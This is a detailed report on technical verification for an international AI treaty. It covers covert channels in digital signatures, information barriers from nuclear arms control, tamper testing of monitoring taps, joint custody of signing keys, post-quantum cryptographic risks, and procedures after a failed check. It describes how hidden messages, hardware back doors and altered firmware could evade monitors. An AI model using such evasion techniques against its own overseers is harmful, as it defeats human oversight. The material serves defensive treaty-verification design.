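4. The host checks the signature using only public numbers. It calculates 3<sup>6</sup> × 6<sup>3</sup> = 157,464, which leaves a remainder of 10 on division by 11. The reading gives 2<sup>5</sup> = 32, which also leaves 10, so the signature is valid.
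5. The monitor knows the secret key, 8, and looks for a digit h such that 48 + 3h ends in 5. Only 9 works, so the monitor has recovered the hidden number.

With these small numbers, the scheme allows four choices of random number, and each gives a different valid signature for the same reading:

| Hidden number | Signature on the reading 5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 9) |
| 3 | (8, 7) |
| 7 | (7, 7) |
| 9 | (6, 3) |

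The host cannot tell from one of these signatures whether the device chose its number at random. By 1998, according to Simmons, the most popular signature schemes could conceal a couple of hundred bits per signature. At that rate, a tap that signed one message a second would need more than 1,200 years to leak a one-terabyte AI model, but a 128-bit encryption key would fit in a single signature.

The monitor can read this channel only if it knows the device's secret key, which is easy to obtain if it built the device. The parties could restrict who holds the signing key, or choose a signature scheme that allows only one valid signature for each message. Either step would close this channel, but the device could still signal through the timing of its messages.

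In 1988 Simmons announced a complete technical solution in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*. The solution links two or more authentication channels, so that each party needs to trust only the part it contributed. Nobody can forge a reading undetected unless all the parties collude, and every party can read all the data. But the solution assumes that a suitable measuring device already exists and that a cheater can only manipulate its data, so it does not cover a host that alters the device or a monitor that builds a second function into it.

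### Information barriers

If a treaty requires a country to dismantle nuclear warheads, inspectors need to know that the object in the container is a real warhead. Its radiation can show this, but a full measurement would also reveal how the warhead works. An information barrier takes the measurement inside a closed box and displays only a pass or a fail, so both states have to trust the device.

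*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) describes two ways to check whether an object is a genuine warhead. The attribute method tests for agreed properties, such as a minimum amount of plutonium. The template method compares the object with a warhead that everyone accepts as genuine, perhaps one picked at random from a deployed missile. The template method can use simpler detectors and takes minutes instead of hours, but the device has to store a secret record of the genuine warhead.

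Before using such a box, the host must make sure that it is safe and cannot leak secrets, which is called certification. The inspector must make sure that the box works as intended and that nobody has tampered with it. Arms-control specialists call this authentication, although in computer security the word usually means checking a user's identity.

Authentication by the inspector and certification by the host are each fairly easy alone. As MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012) explain in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, doing both is difficult because each side wants to be the last to inspect the device in private, so neither wants to hand it to the other after checking it.

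The equipment rules in New START, the US–Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, largely favoured the host. According to *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), inspectors who supplied their own equipment had to send it, or copies of it, 30 days ahead. The host could spend up to eight hours partly dismantling it with an inspector present, and stored it between visits. The inspectors then mainly checked that the detector responded to a test source, and did little or nothing to look for software tampering. This was tolerable because the equipment only counted neutrons, mostly to confirm that an object was not nuclear. A device that reads an AI company's traffic would need much stricter checks from both sides.

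### Several copies, chosen at random

MacArthur and colleagues propose that the two sides design the device together and build several identical copies. The host certifies all of them. The inspector then picks one at random to use and at least one other to take home and dismantle, while the rest stay under joint seal as spares.

Suppose there are ten copies of the device, and the inspector dismantles one and uses another. The host's best strategy is to alter five. This gives it a 28 per cent chance that the inspector uses an altered copy and dismantles a clean one, but a 50 per cent chance of exposure. If the inspector dismantles four copies, the host's best chance of success falls to 11 per cent. It gets that by altering two copies, with a 67 per cent chance of exposure.

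Dismantling more copies cannot reduce the host's chance of cheating undetected below 10 per cent, because the inspector might use the only altered copy. To catch that, the inspector would have to dismantle the copy that took the measurement, but the host may fear that it still contains secrets. MacArthur and colleagues therefore want a box that keeps nothing sensitive when it is off.

Both sides of an AI treaty could use this method. The prover would dismantle some of the verifier's taps before installation to look for hidden transmitters. The verifier would later remove some installed taps at random to check whether the prover had altered them. Taps stay in place for years, so the verifier could repeat this check many times. But each side would have to guard the chosen units on the way to its laboratory, and MacArthur and colleagues warn that the practicalities of random selection are poorly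 understood and that it can become cumbersome and expensive.

An inspector can also test a returned device without opening it. Vavrek and colleagues ran a radiation detector through a secret, random sequence of settings, recorded its output, and repeated the sequence after the detector could have been tampered with. In one test, they altered a common software library so that it duplicated 10 per cent of the detected gamma rays during the scheduled inspection. This could let a host remove a tenth of the material from a warhead and still pass. A hash of the main program would not reveal the change, but comparing the outputs from the two runs revealed both kinds of tampering they tried. Malicious code could delete itself after the inspection, so they suggest running the test beforehand as well.

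### What the nuclear prototypes achieved

Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on information barriers in the Trilateral Initiative. To support it, American researchers built a system that measured six attributes of an object. Four computers collected the data and a fifth combined them, so each side had a lot of hardware and software to check. MacArthur and colleagues say that AVNG, a later US–Russian project, partly demonstrated joint development.

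The United Kingdom and Norway began their own project in 2007, the first in which a country without nuclear weapons helped develop an information barrier. Their first prototype detected radioactive cobalt, a stand-in for the material in a warhead. They designed the second to measure the ratio of two forms of plutonium. They used a small 8-bit processor and published the circuit diagrams and software.

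They also rehearsed the negotiations in a 2010 exercise described by the UK government (2012). The host insisted on supplying and operating the inspection equipment, but agreed to random selection and confirmatory inspection. The two sides could therefore compromise on procedure even when the host would not let foreign equipment near its secrets.

Proving that the electronics did only what they were supposed to do was much harder. Kütt and Glaser conclude that after about thirty years of research, nobody had demonstrated a system that a host would allow near a real warhead and that gave the inspector high confidence in the result. In *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads*, Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues (2016) write more generally that there is "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system" (quoted in Cankaya). Their proposal protects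 the secret measurement without electronics or software.

Kütt and Glaser built an information barrier from an Apple IIe, a home computer of the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor has only 4,237 transistors, and hobbyists have mapped every one. They argue that nobody designing a chip in the 1970s could have planted a back door for an inspection system that did not exist yet. In 150 measurements of each, the machine clearly distinguished a cobalt source from the same source with a little caesium added. The inspector would still have to confirm that the chip was an old 6502 and not a modern copy.

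*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitoring circuit with no processor. The circuit has about 500 separate parts, each around a centimetre across, which either side can X-ray or cut open. It counts neutrons only within agreed time windows and shows the total on a row of lights. The full signal, which could reveal secrets, passes through only 15 of the parts. In tests, the circuit distinguished highly enriched uranium from depleted uranium.

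Kowitt and colleagues acknowledge that someone could still swap a part during manufacture or shipping, and that they have not worked out how to check the detector, cables and power supply. Simplicity also limits what such a device can do. The Apple would handle about 2,000 radiation counts a second, while a tap on a typical data-centre link has to hash up to 100 gigabits a second, which no circuit of 500 parts could do.

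### Simple optics around untrusted chips

Cankaya proposes leaving the complex work to chips that only one side trusts, and controlling what those chips can send with parts simple enough for both sides to inspect. The most important part is the optical splitter, whose fused glass fibres an inspector can examine under a microscope. Another part, the optical isolator, lets light through in only one direction. If either side doubts a part, it should be able to unplug it immediately and take it to a laboratory.

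A hash leaves the verifier's tap as follows:

1. The tap sends the hash as pulses of laser light. A splitter gives the prover a copy, which the prover compares with its own calculation.
2. The hash may be correct while the light carries something else, since the verifier's laser could vary its wavelength or timing slightly to encode a message. The prover's equipment therefore turns the light into an electrical signal, reads the bits, and sends them again with its own laser, in batches or at random moments. This removes any message hidden in the original light.
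3. The verifier now has to worry that the prover changed the hash before sending it again. As with the verdicts from the isolated room, a copy of the new signal goes back to the verifier's device for comparison, here through a second splitter.

The tap does not add the time to its messages, because the last digits of a very precise time could carry hidden data. The two sides record the time themselves when the hash arrives.

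A hash also avoids the hidden channel that Simmons found. Any given data has only one correct hash, so the tap can't hide a message in its choice of hash. But Cankaya would have the taps sign their hashes, which could bring the channel back. To prevent that, the parties would need a signature scheme that allows only one valid signature per message.

The prover's outgoing traffic needs similar treatment, because the prover could hide the results of forbidden work in it. The results could be hidden in the several numbers in network messages that the sender is supposed to choose at random, such as the one from which a connection starts counting. Making these numbers predictable would help outsiders hijack connections, so Cankaya and colleagues propose that the two sides generate them together by a coin toss, and that a device called an active warden write them into each message. Researchers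 have built a fast warden from a reprogrammed network switch, but nobody has yet built one in fixed circuits, which Cankaya thinks a treaty would probably need.

The two sides can tolerate very different amounts of leakage. MIRI suggests accepting that a few kilobits a second of hidden traffic might leave the monitored data centre, because this makes the defences much cheaper. At 5 kilobits a second, smuggling out a one-terabyte model would take about 50 years. But Cankaya warns that even a few bits could matter if they leaked from the room where the verifier's processors read the prover's secrets.

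The plan also doesn't specify how the verifier's tap should warn the verifier if it finds that the prover has changed a hash. The tap is in the prover's building, and its only line out passes through the prover's equipment. Checking signatures would let the verifier recognise a changed hash, and missing hashes would be obvious. But if hashes stopped arriving, the verifier could not tell whether a cable had broken or the prover was blocking a warning.

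Other teams are working on the same approach. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes a verifier's device that records commitments to all encrypted traffic, again without requiring either side to trust the other's hardware. The engineering firm Amodo says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that it is building a pilot that combines network taps with replay on a rack of NVIDIA H200s. A working pilot would answer some questions about speed and cost, but only hostile testing by both sides could show whether the design keeps secrets.

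### Would an open chip design help?

Splitters reduce the need for trusted chips but don't eliminate it, because each side still has to trust its own chips. Even the part of a tap that turns light into bits contains a sophisticated signal processor. Cankaya notes that securing the supply chain for such processors takes years and expensive facilities, even when only one country has to trust the result.

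Open designs could make some of this easier. OpenTitan, a project that Google and several partners announced in 2019, publishes the design of a small security chip. Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA announced in 2022, is an open design for a security block inside a larger processor. The block measures the processor's firmware at startup and supports attestation. Engineers from both states could search these designs for flaws and agree on what every circuit is for. They cannot do that with NVIDIA's H100 because much of its design is secret.

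A published design also gives inspectors something to compare with a finished chip, but it cannot prove that the factory followed the design. A survey cited by Cankaya and colleagues lists several ways to subvert a chip, including malicious circuits in components bought from other designers, changes to the trace elements in the silicon, and swapping the piece of silicon inside the package. An update cannot repair any of these. Publishing the design helps mainly against the malicious circuits. Even then, inspectors with the full design could miss a back door, because the one that Dorschel and colleagues designed to escape detection by electron microscopes was in an open-source processor.

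Caliptra would also occupy only a small part of an AI accelerator, and the other circuits would remain secret. So verifiers could examine how the chip signs its reports, but not everything that might interfere with the signing.

Cankaya advises researchers to give low priority to processors that two rival states would both trust. Open designs look more useful for the small processors that each state builds for itself. Each state could make these in a factory it controls, if necessary with an older process whose larger features are easier to inspect. The other state would not have to trust the chips, because the open design would tell it what they were supposed to do and it could check their outputs against those of its own chips.

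The two states should publish two different processor designs rather than both build the same one, because processors with the same design would share its mistakes.

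## Who should hold the verification keys?

Both states can examine a monitoring device and agree on what it does, but whoever holds the key that signs its firmware can later change how it behaves. A treaty could depend on at least five kinds of secret key.

| Key | What it signs | What misuse would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Certifying key | Certificates that a chip is genuine | Inventing chips, or reporting in a real chip's name |
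| Firmware key | Updates that a device will install | Changing what every device of that type records or reveals |
| Sensor key | Readings from one tap or meter | Forging that device's readings |
| Licence key | Permission for a chip to keep running | Allowing forbidden work or, by withholding licences, stopping a country's chips |
| Revocation key | Lists of chips and firmware versions that no longer count | Discrediting honest machines, or hiding a theft by leaving a stolen key off the list |

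Today manufacturers hold the certifying and firmware keys. NVIDIA's H100, for example, checks at start-up that its firmware is signed, according to Ansari. NVIDIA, AMD and Intel are all American, so one government could try to give orders to all three. China could do the same to Hygon. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for verification built into AI chips.

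NVIDIA could be ordered to sign a malicious version of its firmware and add the hash to its published list of approved firmware. The verifier can guard against this without altering any chips by keeping its own list of versions that its engineers have examined. NVIDIA could still sign any firmware, but a hash missing from the verifier's list would show up in the machine's reports, provided the chip measures firmware before running it.

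### One key, three holders

Joint custody means that no party can use a key alone. If one party creates the key and then splits it, that party could keep a copy. In a threshold signature scheme, the holders can instead create the key together, so the whole key never exists in one place.

Suppose two rival states, A and B, and a neutral party, N, want any two of them to be able to sign together. They can use Shamir's secret sharing, the method used in TeeDAO, in which the secret is the height where a line crosses the vertical axis. To keep the numbers small, this example counts on an 11-hour clock, so 13 becomes 2.

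Each party secretly picks a random line. It sends A the line's height at x = 1, B the height at x = 2 and N the height at x = 3. Each party then adds up the three numbers it has, including the one from its own line.

| | A's number (x = 1) | B's number (x = 2) | N's number (x = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From A's line, 1 + 2x | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| From B's line, 2 + x | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| From N's line, 4 + 3x | 7 | 10 | 2 |
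| Total (the party's share) | 2 | 8 | 3 |

The shares lie on the sum of the three lines, 7 + 6x, so the secret key is 7. No party has calculated the key, because none has seen all three lines. A's share of 2 is consistent with every possible key from 0 to 10.

Now A and B want to sign a firmware update whose hash is 5:

1. In this simplified scheme, a signature is the key times the hash. Someone with the whole key would get 7 × 5 = 35, which is 2 on the 11-hour clock.
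2. A multiplies its share by the hash and gets 2 × 5 = 10. B gets 8 × 5 = 40, which becomes 7. These are partial signatures.
3. On a straight line, the height at 0 is twice the height at 1 minus the height at 2. Anyone can therefore combine the partial signatures: 2 × 10 − 7 = 13, which becomes 2, the correct signature.

B and N would get the same signature with a different formula, three times B's partial signature minus twice N's. N's partial signature is 3 × 5 = 15, which becomes 4, so the result is again 3 × 7 − 2 × 4 = 13.

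With numbers this small, anyone could divide the signature by the hash to find the key. Real schemes multiply points on an elliptic curve, which cryptographers have long considered infeasible to reverse. Xu and colleagues adapted one of these schemes, called BLS, for TeeDAO. BLS allows only one valid signature per message, so a signer cannot use it to send the hidden messages that Simmons described.

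The parties can also refresh their shares regularly, as TeeDAO's committee does. Adding the line 4x, for example, changes the shares to 6, 5 and 4 but leaves the key at 7, so the chips can keep the same public key. But refreshing protects only against theft, because two holders who cheat together can still rebuild the key at any time.

Petrie and Aarne propose a simpler method for firmware updates. Each party has its own complete key, and the device stores all the public keys. It hashes the update, counts the valid signatures from different parties, and installs the update if there are enough. The device needs more memory, but the signatures show who approved the update. A threshold signature usually looks the same whichever holders took part, so the parties would have to keep separate records of who signed.

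Neither method helps if the manufacturer has secretly given the chip a second key that unlocks it. Inspectors would have to look for such a key in the chip's design and in the finished silicon.

### Who can forge and who can block?

If k of n holders must sign, any k of them acting together can sign anything, and any n − k + 1 can block a signature by refusing. These two numbers add up to n + 1, so for a given n, raising k makes forgery harder but obstruction easier.

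| Rule | Who can forge | Who can block | After one rival withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both rivals must sign | Only the two together | Either rival | Nobody can sign |
| Any two of three | Any two, including a rival with the neutral party | Any two | The other rival and the neutral party can still sign |
| Eight of 15 states | Any eight | Any eight | Any eight of the other 14 can still sign |

Requiring both rivals' approval is the safest rule against forgery, because neither gains by forging evidence against itself. But it gives each of them a permanent veto. If one leaves the treaty, the other cannot approve a security update even for its own machines.

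If any two of the three keys are enough, the agreement can survive one party's withdrawal, but each rival has to fear that the other will get use of the neutral party's key through bribery, threats or theft. The neutral party's equipment is another weak point, because the only two makers of cryptographic devices with the highest FIPS 140 rating are American.

Bribing a majority is harder when more states hold keys, but alliances matter more than the number of members. If eight of the 15 states belong to one alliance, they can sign whatever they want. Requiring 12 states to agree would prevent this, but any four could then block a signature.

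The effect of a missing signature matters as much as the number of signatures required. If the parties can't agree on a firmware update, the old version stays in use, but if they can't agree on an operating licence, the chips stop working. A veto that is tolerable for updates could therefore be very dangerous for licences.

### Different rules for different keys

The rule for each key should depend on how much harm a mistake would do and how easily the parties could reverse it. Malicious firmware could spread to every device and falsify its records, so both rivals should have to approve firmware. Either rival should be able to suspend a chip's key without the other's consent, because a wrongful suspension only means that the verifier has to check that chip some other way for a while.

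| Decision | Who must agree | Result if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Approve firmware | Both rivals | The old version stays in use |
| Certify a new chip | Both rivals or, after 30 days, one rival and the neutral party | The chip stays off the register |
| Suspend a chip's key or a firmware version | Either rival | Does not apply |
| Restore a suspended key or version | Any two of three | The suspension continues |
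| Change these rules | All three | The old rules remain |

The table leaves out sensor readings because a committee can't approve thousands of them a second. Each device has to sign its own readings, and protection comes from using several devices built by different parties.

Suppose state B is secretly exploiting a flaw in the current firmware. State A proposes a repair, but B refuses to sign it. B could keep cheating if every change required unanimous approval, so the rules let A suspend the flawed version on its own. Reports from B's machines then stop counting. A's own machines probably run the same firmware, so A loses its reports too, which gives it a reason not to suspend versions lightly.

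A could also abuse this power by suspending a sound version and offering a replacement with a hidden back door. B can refuse the replacement and accept more inspections in the meantime, which is inconvenient but lets B's machines keep running.

The same limit makes mass suspensions less useful as a weapon. If A suspended the keys of all 10,000 accelerators at one of B's sites, the accelerators could keep working, and A would lose its own remote evidence about them. If suspended chips had to stop, however, A could shut down B's AI industry on its word alone. Suspension should therefore never cancel a licence automatically. Baker and colleagues urge similar caution about verification mechanisms that can also be used for enforcement, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

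Petrie and Aarne also suggest that replacing the whole system might need a supermajority, while changing a setting within an agreed range might need fewer votes. In their design, an update can also change who may sign later updates and how many signatures they need. This is useful when a state joins or leaves, but it has to be the hardest kind of update to approve. Otherwise eight of 15 states could vote to lower the requirement to five, and five states could then approve any update without the others.

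### Licences signed by several governments

With existing chips, it is difficult to move the power to approve firmware from the manufacturer to the treaty's parties. The manufacturer could sign one last update that accepts later versions only with the parties' signatures. But if the chip's permanent start-up code still accepts anything the manufacturer signs, the manufacturer can replace that update. The verifier might see the change in the attestation reports but could not prevent it. The FlexHEG design avoids this problem by moving approval to a separate guarantee processor, which accepts only updates that the agreed parties have signed.

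Petrie and Aarne point out that verification doesn't require the power to force updates, because a report shows which version of the rules a device is running, but enforcement does, because an operator could otherwise decline to install a stricter version. They suggest operating licences that expire and specify the oldest version allowed. The guarantee processor would stop the accelerator if it had run too long without a new licence or if its version was too old.

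A licence's length determines how long an operator can ignore a new rule. With three-month licences, a site with 10,000 accelerators could do 7.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations before it had to update, 78 times the strict treaty threshold. Daily licences would bring this below the threshold, but a missed delivery would halt the site. Deliveries need not leak data, because the licences can arrive over a link that physically carries data in only one direction.

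Several proposals would have governments jointly sign such permissions. Ansari's survey describes versions in which all the required parties must sign before a large training run can start. It also describes one in which all or a majority of a set of governments must approve each operating licence. The survey compares this to the rule that two people must act together to launch a nuclear weapon.

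Ansari rates multiparty control as "speculative", the lowest of four grades, because nobody has built a prototype. Open questions include how to manage the keys, what to do when a signatory doesn't respond, who chooses the signatories, and how much delay the approvals would add. Threshold signatures already work in software, so the signing itself is much more mature than the rating might suggest. Multiparty control still lacks a chip that enforces the result and an agreement on who may withhold a signature.

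That agreement may be the harder part. Ansari thinks the main objection to remote shutdown is political, because many states would refuse to give anyone that power over their chips. If the power were shared so that both rivals had to sign every licence, either could stop all the chips in both countries by refusing. If each licence instead needed eight of 15 signatures, an alliance with eight of the signatories could stop the chips of a state outside it.

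One safeguard is a basic mode that nobody can revoke, in which chips without a licence keep running at reduced speed. Petrie and Aarne note that the right speed is hard to choose, since a high one leaves the treaty little control and a very low one is almost a shutdown. Nobody could fix a security flaw in the basic mode without the chip owner's cooperation, either.

### When the signature method fails

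Splitting a signing key among several holders is useless if an attacker can calculate it from the public key. The attacker could then sign firmware, certificates and licences in the holders' names without any of the shares. New mathematics could make this possible, and so could a large quantum computer, which would break the elliptic-curve signatures that AMD, Intel and NVIDIA use for attestation.

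AI has made new mathematical attacks a more immediate concern. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports an attack on HAWK, a signature method designed to resist quantum computers. NIST, the US standards agency, was considering HAWK for standardisation, and the method had survived two years of expert review. Claude Mythos Preview found the attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not an expert in this kind of cryptography.

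The attack halves HAWK's effective key size. For the smallest version, it cut the expected work of finding a key from 2<sup>64</sup> steps to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remained impractical to attack, and nobody had deployed HAWK. Its designers withdrew it the next day, according to The Hacker News (2026).

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the methods, but said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed and advised people to assume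 that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. No official source has confirmed that RSA or elliptic curves are affected.

Both companies plan to move their own systems to post-quantum methods by mid-2027. Chips are much slower to change. The US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) warns that the methods used in firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase, so owners may have to replace the hardware. For example, each of Petrie's security circuits would check elliptic-curve signatures with about 9,000 logic gates and hold its public key in permanent memory, so neither the method nor the key could change. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with new built-in hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace the old ones in frontier AI development.

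Waiting for a perfect cryptographic method won't solve the problem either. In November 2026, Anthropic described a quantum attack on the type of mathematics behind two of NIST's post-quantum standards, ML-KEM for encryption and ML-DSA for signatures. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that the attack would need vastly more computation against these standards than earlier attacks, which were already far beyond practical reach. But CIRG expects the attack to improve. It recommends combining methods with different mathematical foundations and building systems in which each method is quick to replace. Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports that, in its advice, the NSA treats the ability to replace a method as no less important than its strength.

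For treaty devices, this favours Petrie and Aarne's method of counting separate signatures. It works with any signature scheme, whereas the shortcut that combines partial signatures depends on the arithmetic of elliptic curves. Post-quantum signatures built from hashes have no such shortcut, because hashing does not preserve sums. Separate signatures also let state A sign with ML-DSA and state B with a hash-based scheme. If both must approve an update, someone who breaks one scheme can forge only one approval.

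Checking ML-DSA signatures requires a larger device. Each signature takes at least 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve signature, so it would be hard to fit the check into thousands of tiny circuits. A single guarantee processor has more room. The NSA advises buyers to make sure systems have enough processing power and memory for future methods.

Devices also need the replacement signature method before the old one fails. An update that installs a new method must be signed with the old one, and an attacker who can forge that signature could install a different update first. The parties should therefore build in a second method, with its own keys, from the start.

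Rival states may not learn of a weakness at the same time. Anthropic and OpenAI reported their findings to the US government and are not publishing their methods. If a treaty with China had depended on the affected cryptography, Washington would have known more than Beijing about its weaknesses. Either state should therefore be able to demand a switch to the built-in second method without proving that the first is broken. A state that abused this right would have to switch its own machines too.

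Evidence from before the switch needs protection too. Once someone can forge the old signatures, a signature alone no longer shows that a report from the previous year is authentic. The verifier can prevent this problem by hashing its whole archive while the old method is still secure and giving the hash to every party. An archive containing a report forged later would not match that hash, as long as the hash function remains secure.

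## What should happen when a check fails?

Good keys and archives can show that a report is false, but this deters a state only if a response follows. *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960) argued that the risk of detection will not stop a state unless it expects the consequences to outweigh its gains. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) quotes a further warning that a state may cheat if it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

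Data centres make this harder because their machines fail all the time, almost always for innocent reasons. A cheat can hide violations among these failures if the verifier ignores them, but the treaty will soon collapse if every failure is treated as a violation.

### When does detection deter?

*Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2009) defines the covert adversary mathematically. Two parties compute something together from private data, and either may cheat in any way. If a party's strategy succeeds in cheating with probability p, the other party must detect it with probability at least ε × p, where ε is called the deterrence factor. In one of the paper's protocols, the first party sends ten scrambled copies of a program, and the second party opens nine at random to check them. If the first party alters one copy, it escapes detection only if that copy stays closed,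 so ε is about 9/10.

Cankaya applies the idea to treaties. Cheating doesn't pay if

chance of detection × cost of getting caught > gain from cheating

Suppose a forbidden model is worth 100 units to a state, the state would lose 300 if caught, and the verifier detects half of all attempts. The expected loss is 150, which is more than the model is worth, so the state complies. Now suppose the state can blame a technical fault, and other governments believe it four times out of ten. The chance that they hold it responsible drops from 50 to 30 per cent, and the expected loss drops to 90. This is less than the model is worth, so the state gains by cheating even though the monitoring equipment works as well as before.

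This assumes that the state keeps the model even if it gets caught. Aumann and Lindell compare such a rule to letting a captured bank robber keep the money, and their strictest definition ensures that a cheat who gets caught learns nothing. The treaty equivalent is to stop the training run before it finishes. The state then gains only in the 70 per cent of cases where nobody holds it responsible, so its expected gain is 70 units. This is less than the expected cost of 90, so the state complies again. A fast response can therefore deter cheating even when the state has some chance of escaping blame.

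The response also has to do more than restore the earlier situation. If the injured state merely resumes its own training, the cheating state keeps its head start. Iklé described the cheat's view of such a response as "heads you lose, tails we're even", and thought punishment would be a better deterrent. But Iklé expected injured governments to hesitate, because punishing a violation might endanger other policies they cared about more.

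### Eighty-eight false alarms a year

Aumann and Lindell require that a protocol almost never accuse an honest party, because otherwise a cheater could blame the accusation on an anomaly in the protocol. A building full of hardware can't meet this standard the way a cryptographic protocol can.

If each of a site's 10,000 chips sends a report every hour, the site sends 87.6 million reports a year. If one report in a million fails for an innocent reason, the site raises about 88 false alarms a year, or one every four days. A treaty covering a million chips would have 24 a day. These figures leave out reports that never arrive because a chip has broken down, which would be far more common.

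A state that secretly trains on 100 accelerators for 116 days would have about 28 innocent alarms in that time. If its cheating caused one more, the verifier would have to pick it out of 29.

Counting alarms does not help much. If the count averages 88 a year, it will reach 98 or more by chance in about one year in seven, so ten extra alarms caused by cheating would not stand out. Patterns are more useful. If failures were random, two in one month from the same eight-chip server would occur at this site about once every four years. A bad part could also cause such a cluster, but the cluster would still justify a closer look.

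Each common fault leaves evidence that the verifier can check.

| Cause | What the verifier sees | Evidence of an innocent fault |
|---|---|---|
| Bit flip, in which a stray particle or weak memory cell changes a 0 to a 1 | Stored data do not match their hash | Changing one bit back restores the match |
| Expired certificate | Many chips fail at the same moment | The signatures are valid and the renewed certificates cover the same keys |
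| Replaced part | An unknown chip, or a GPU paired with the wrong processor | The repair record and the removed part match the register |
| Unrepeatable computation | A replay gives a different answer | Correcting one recorded setting reproduces the answer exactly |

To test for a bit flip in a hash covering 150 packets of 200 bytes, an ordinary computer can change each of the 240,000 bits in turn, recalculating the hash each time, in about a minute. A match is strong evidence that the fault was innocent. After a failed replay, the replay computers can try other values for the number of requests the chips processed together, which is the setting most likely to be wrong because it keeps changing.

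The verifier should also consider when the prover reports a fault. In Cankaya's plan, the prover recalculates every outgoing hash as it leaves the building and can therefore report a faulty network tap within minutes. The verifier should be more sceptical if the prover first mentions the fault months later, after the verifier has picked the affected hash for checking.

Cankaya wants both sides to test the system beforehand and learn which false alarms are typical. The draft cites the overconfident assessment of Iraq's weapons programmes as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical signs. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda (2026) draws a similar lesson from nuclear arms control: good verification avoids worst-case thinking.

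### Six steps after an alarm

Cankaya calls for an agreed procedure that discloses more at each level and always ends by attributing the failure to error or malice, but does not specify the steps. The table outlines one possible set of steps, with deadlines counted from the alarm.

| Step | Points to a fault | Points to cheating | What the prover may keep secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Repeat the check (one hour) | The check passes | It fails again, or no reply comes | Everything the check does not normally reveal |
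| 2. Demand the stored records (one day) | They match earlier hashes and explain the failure | They are missing or do not match | The data, which only the isolated room receives |
| 3. Isolate the machine (one day) | The fault persists when the machine runs alone | Staff open or restart it first | Its models and data |
| 4. Inspect it jointly (five days) | A defective part reproduces the fault | An added device, altered firmware or a repaired seal | Screens, labels and the contents of memory |
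| 5. Widen the sample (ten days) | Other machines pass, or share a known manufacturing defect | Other machines have the same alteration | The same as in step 4 |
| 6. Refer it to a political body (two weeks) | Both sides' engineers agree on a cause | The prover refuses access, or its explanation fails a test | Everything except the agreed findings |

If repeating the check clears nine alarms in ten, about nine a year remain at this site. Isolating one server for a week after each would use 63 server-days a year, or 0.014 per cent of the site's annual capacity, so the prover has little reason to object. A pass on the second attempt should still be recorded, because a cheating prover may have restored the approved program between the two checks.

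The records test addresses the excuse that a computer crashed. Aumann and Lindell note that a party can save its inputs and incoming messages to disk before it replies, then restart from the same point after a crash. They would find it highly suspicious if the crash also destroyed the disk at the critical moment. A treaty could require copies of these records in two buildings and treat the loss of both as a failed check.

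Staff should isolate a machine by unplugging its network cables, but leave the power on to preserve the evidence in its memory. Isolating a machine warns the prover, and if the prover has altered 12 other servers, a technician could remove the devices from all of them in two hours. The verifier should stop all repairs at the site when it isolates the first machine, and watch the hall by camera until it has finished checking the wider sample. Even a ten-day stop would leave only about 50 failed accelerators waiting for repair.

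Inspectors would have to open about 275 servers at random to have a 95 per cent chance of finding one of those 12. They should start with servers that the same technicians serviced or that contain memory from the same delivery.

An added circuit board shows that somebody meant to cheat, but not who gave the order. A government could blame a rogue employee or a company. The treaty could remove this excuse by making the state responsible for every device in its declared data centres, with intent affecting only the size of the penalty. The prover may also refuse a step to protect its secrets, but the case should then move to the next step instead of ending.

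By the last step, the verifier has to persuade other governments. *Calling Out Cheaters* extends Aumann and Lindell's model so that a party who detects cheating also gets a certificate that proves it to outsiders. The certificate reveals nothing about that party's own data and cannot be forged to frame the innocent. A verdict signed by both states' processors in the isolated room could similarly prove to other governments that the records did not match, though it would not show why.

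### Who decides, and how quickly?

Arms-control treaties often send disputes to a standing body first. The 1972 agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union created a Standing Consultative Commission to handle compliance questions, and the Chemical Weapons Convention has its own organisation, which investigates allegations. Daley imagines a jointly run technical secretariat for AI that would compare chip records with other monitoring and request access when something looked wrong.

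Talks over a suspected violation can take too long. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty prohibited an early-warning radar. The Soviet Union said the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed, and didn't admit the violation until 1989. During a six-year delay like that, 100 accelerators could complete 18 forbidden training runs.

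An explanation that sounds suspicious can turn out to be mostly true. When IAEA inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium in Iran in 2003, Iran said they had arrived on second-hand equipment from abroad. The agency compared the particles with samples from parts that Pakistan provided, and reported in 2005 that the results tended to support Iran's account of most of them. The verifier of an AI treaty could settle such questions faster by keeping reference parts from every delivery of chips and memory.

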